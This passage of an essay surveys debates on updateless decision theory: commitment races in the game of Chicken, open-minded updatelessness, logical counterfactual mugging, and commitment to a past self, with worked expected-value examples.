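The post generalises the favourable case. An agent can safely learn anything that the predictor will hold fixed, because a policy can always ignore what the agent has learned. It should therefore update on all such information before choosing a policy. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly cover uncertainty about mathematics. The advice also requires the agent to know what each predictor will hold fixed, which it may not know when it has to commit.

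### Why updatelessness may leave most problems unsolved

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent faces a trade-off whenever it decides how much its future actions should depend on information it gets later. Making them depend more on that information helps the agent respond well to what others do, but sometimes lets others exploit it. In Soto's view, no rule can settle the trade-off independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will settle it differently.

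Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never be terrified of information. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant to remain consistent. Soto agreed and said his argument concerned whether an act should depend on the information, regardless of whether the agent learns it.

The game of Chicken shows the difficulty. If both players choose Dove, each gets 3, and if both choose Hawk, each gets nothing. If only one chooses Hawk, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each agent writes a program that can read the other's. A stubborn program always plays Hawk, while a flexible program plays Dove against a stubborn program or another flexible one.

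Suppose an agent assigns probability r to the other program being flexible, regardless of which program the agent writes. A stubborn program has an expected value of 5r and a flexible one has 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r, so the agent writes a stubborn program if r is above one third.

| First agent's r | Second agent's r | Programs | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Both flexible | 3 and 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | First stubborn, second flexible | 5 and 1 |
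| 0.6 | 0.6 | Both stubborn | 0 and 0 |

All these agents maximise expected utility from their priors, and none makes an error by its own standards. An agent that waited to see the other's program would avoid the worst result, but it would let the other write a stubborn program first. The pressure to commit before the other side does, and so before thinking much, is called a commitment race.

Two agents that know they run the same code with the same prior can avoid the clash. Each expects the other to write the same program it does, so a stubborn program is worth nothing and a flexible one is worth 3. Soto is concerned with agents that started from different beliefs and may commit before those beliefs have had time to converge.

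Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to reach a Pareto-optimal result, one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Soto doubts that intelligence alone will be enough. A Go player who improves will beat humans more easily but will find it no easier to beat a copy of itself. He thinks coordination may be more like playing a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at getting a larger share. Nobody in the exchange shows which ability would grow faster, so his argument is a reason for doubt but doesn't establish that coordination will fail.

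One commenter proposed a compromise in which agents update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging but refuse in the logical version after calculating a losing digit of pi. The commenter accepted that loss because thinking clearly would never count against the agent, and because the logical version seemed rare. If it did arise, the agent could protect itself by making another agent in advance.

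Soto replied, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that there may be no sharp line between the two kinds of information. The commenter thought the line clear enough for an agent with a given prior over universes and a definite observation channel. Soto's other reply, which is harder to answer, was that situations like logical counterfactual mugging might arise when agents bargain, and that an agent that makes a protective successor must choose that successor before thinking much, so it may choose badly.

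The self-modification-only agent, S, can always use the commenter's remedy of making another agent, since that is all it does. Even if S updates on its calculations, it writes a program that pays for every digit S hasn't yet worked out.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Calculation can change the probability of a possibility the agent already had in mind, but an agent can also commit before it has thought of an important possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that an agent should revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities, then evaluate its commitments by the revised prior. In the forum version, an agent called Alice becomes aware that a predictor might be "Crazy". She could keep judging her commitments by her original prior, or use the prior she should have had if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now.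 The post favours the revised prior.

Suppose an agent has committed to pay in the pi problem and then realises that Omega might be an impostor who always asks for $1 and never rewards anyone. If the revised prior probability of an impostor is i, paying is worth 0.5(1 − i) − i = 0.5 − 1.5i, so the agent should keep its commitment if i is below one third.

If i is 0.2, the commitment is still worth $0.20, so the agent pays even after Omega, or somebody claiming to be Omega, has asked for the money. An agent that updated on the request and the digit would refuse, because by then paying can only lose it $1. Open-minded updatelessness therefore differs from ordinary updating in that it lets the agent add the impostor to its prior but not discard the worlds in which the digit is 1.

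LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry Abram Demski edited in May 2026, describes an approach that aims to combine the advantages of updating and not updating by allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

The difficult part is choosing i. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. In the example, the rule keeps the two values of the digit equally likely if there is no impostor, but it doesn't determine i, and the agent's decision depends on i. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of something new can blur the boundary between old and new commitments. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (2022), Richard Pettigrew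 finds that the arguments that support a single rule for responding to new evidence support several rules for growing awareness.

Soto thinks open-mindedness doesn't remove his trade-off, but does help to find partial commitments that look good given what we now know about game theory. A defender answered that if an agent knows of a specific way open-mindedness could hurt it, such as other agents punishing it, the policy itself can recommend stopping, and that otherwise the agent has no good reason to assume such a danger. But this defence can't protect an agent from dangers it hasn't thought of, and another agent might choose which possibilities to bring to its attention.

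### Keeping faith with a past self

More recently, Elias Schmied proposed in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* that the puzzles of updatelessness are about commitment rather than decision theory. He imagines a single "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On this view, someone who later pays Omega is cooperating with their past self, even if the payment is irrational under standard decision theory. The agent still needs a theory of how its choices affect or indicate other things, so the dispute between causal and evidential theories remains.

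Schmied tests this on an example by the philosopher William MacAskill. A person must take one of two boxes. The right box will cover the room in glitter. The left box contains a live bomb, which the person can see. A predictor would have kept the left box empty if it had predicted that the person would take that box on seeing a bomb. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. If the glitter is as bad as losing $100, committing in advance to the left box is better unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Anyone who made that commitment and now sees the bomb must take the left box and burn to death. One reader said that he would keep a commitment that cost him a few hundred dollars, but not this one.

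Yudkowsky replied that a causal agent that makes a grand commitment becomes son of CDT, which differs from an FDT agent and loses every commitment race. Schmied answered that nobody has predicted humans' pre-commitment selves in enough detail for the difference to matter. His answer may be right about people, but it doesn't cover a program whose old code somebody has kept. Another reader thought the commitment would apply only to things one learns after making it, so it would never lead anyone to pay over a digit of pi they already knew. A supporter suggested choosing a cut-off for each decision and asking what an ideal past self would have chosen with the information available then, but someone would still have to choose the cut-offs.

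Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He would prefer a theory in which we should always do what is rational, without having to force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied said he offered the idea mainly to help people discuss their smaller disagreements first, and that he doesn't think it ultimately works.

Philosophers have a related debate about plans. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will later want and makes only plans it will carry out. It knows that it would refuse Omega after losing the toss, so it never plans to pay. A resolute chooser plans to pay and does so. Dai pointed out that the sophisticated chooser never breaks a plan, yet before the toss it would rewrite itself to pay if it could. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, including some that rely on it being rational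 not to reconsider. A self-modification-only agent doesn't need that kind of resolve, because if it writes a program that pays and never calls S again, nothing is left to reconsider the plan.

### Rule, prior and timing

Two agents disagree about the optimisation rule if they would write different programs given the same M, U and moment of choice. Sophisticated and resolute choosers disagree about the rule in this sense, because only sophisticated choosers limit their ranking to plans that their later selves would want to carry out. Two agents also disagree about the rule if, once the coin has landed, one would use the prior and the other the updated probabilities.

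The stubborn and flexible agents in Chicken follow the same rule but have different priors. The dispute about paying for a known digit is also about the prior, because it depends on whether M should still give the other digit a positive probability. Open-minded updatelessness lets the agent replace its prior and then maximise as before. Schmied and Dai could write the same program and still disagree about whether to call its later acts rational.

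S must also decide when to write its program, which, for uncertainty about mathematics, means deciding how long M calculates first. Suppose that after one second, M uses a crude shortcut and assigns a probability of only 0.3 to the digit being 1. Since this is below one third, S writes a program that refuses. A minute later, M would have discarded the shortcut as worthless and returned to one half, and S would have written a program that pays. After a day, M would have calculated the digit, and if it were 0, S would again have written a program that refuses. McAllister's formula ranks the programs in each case, but it doesn't determine how long M should run first.
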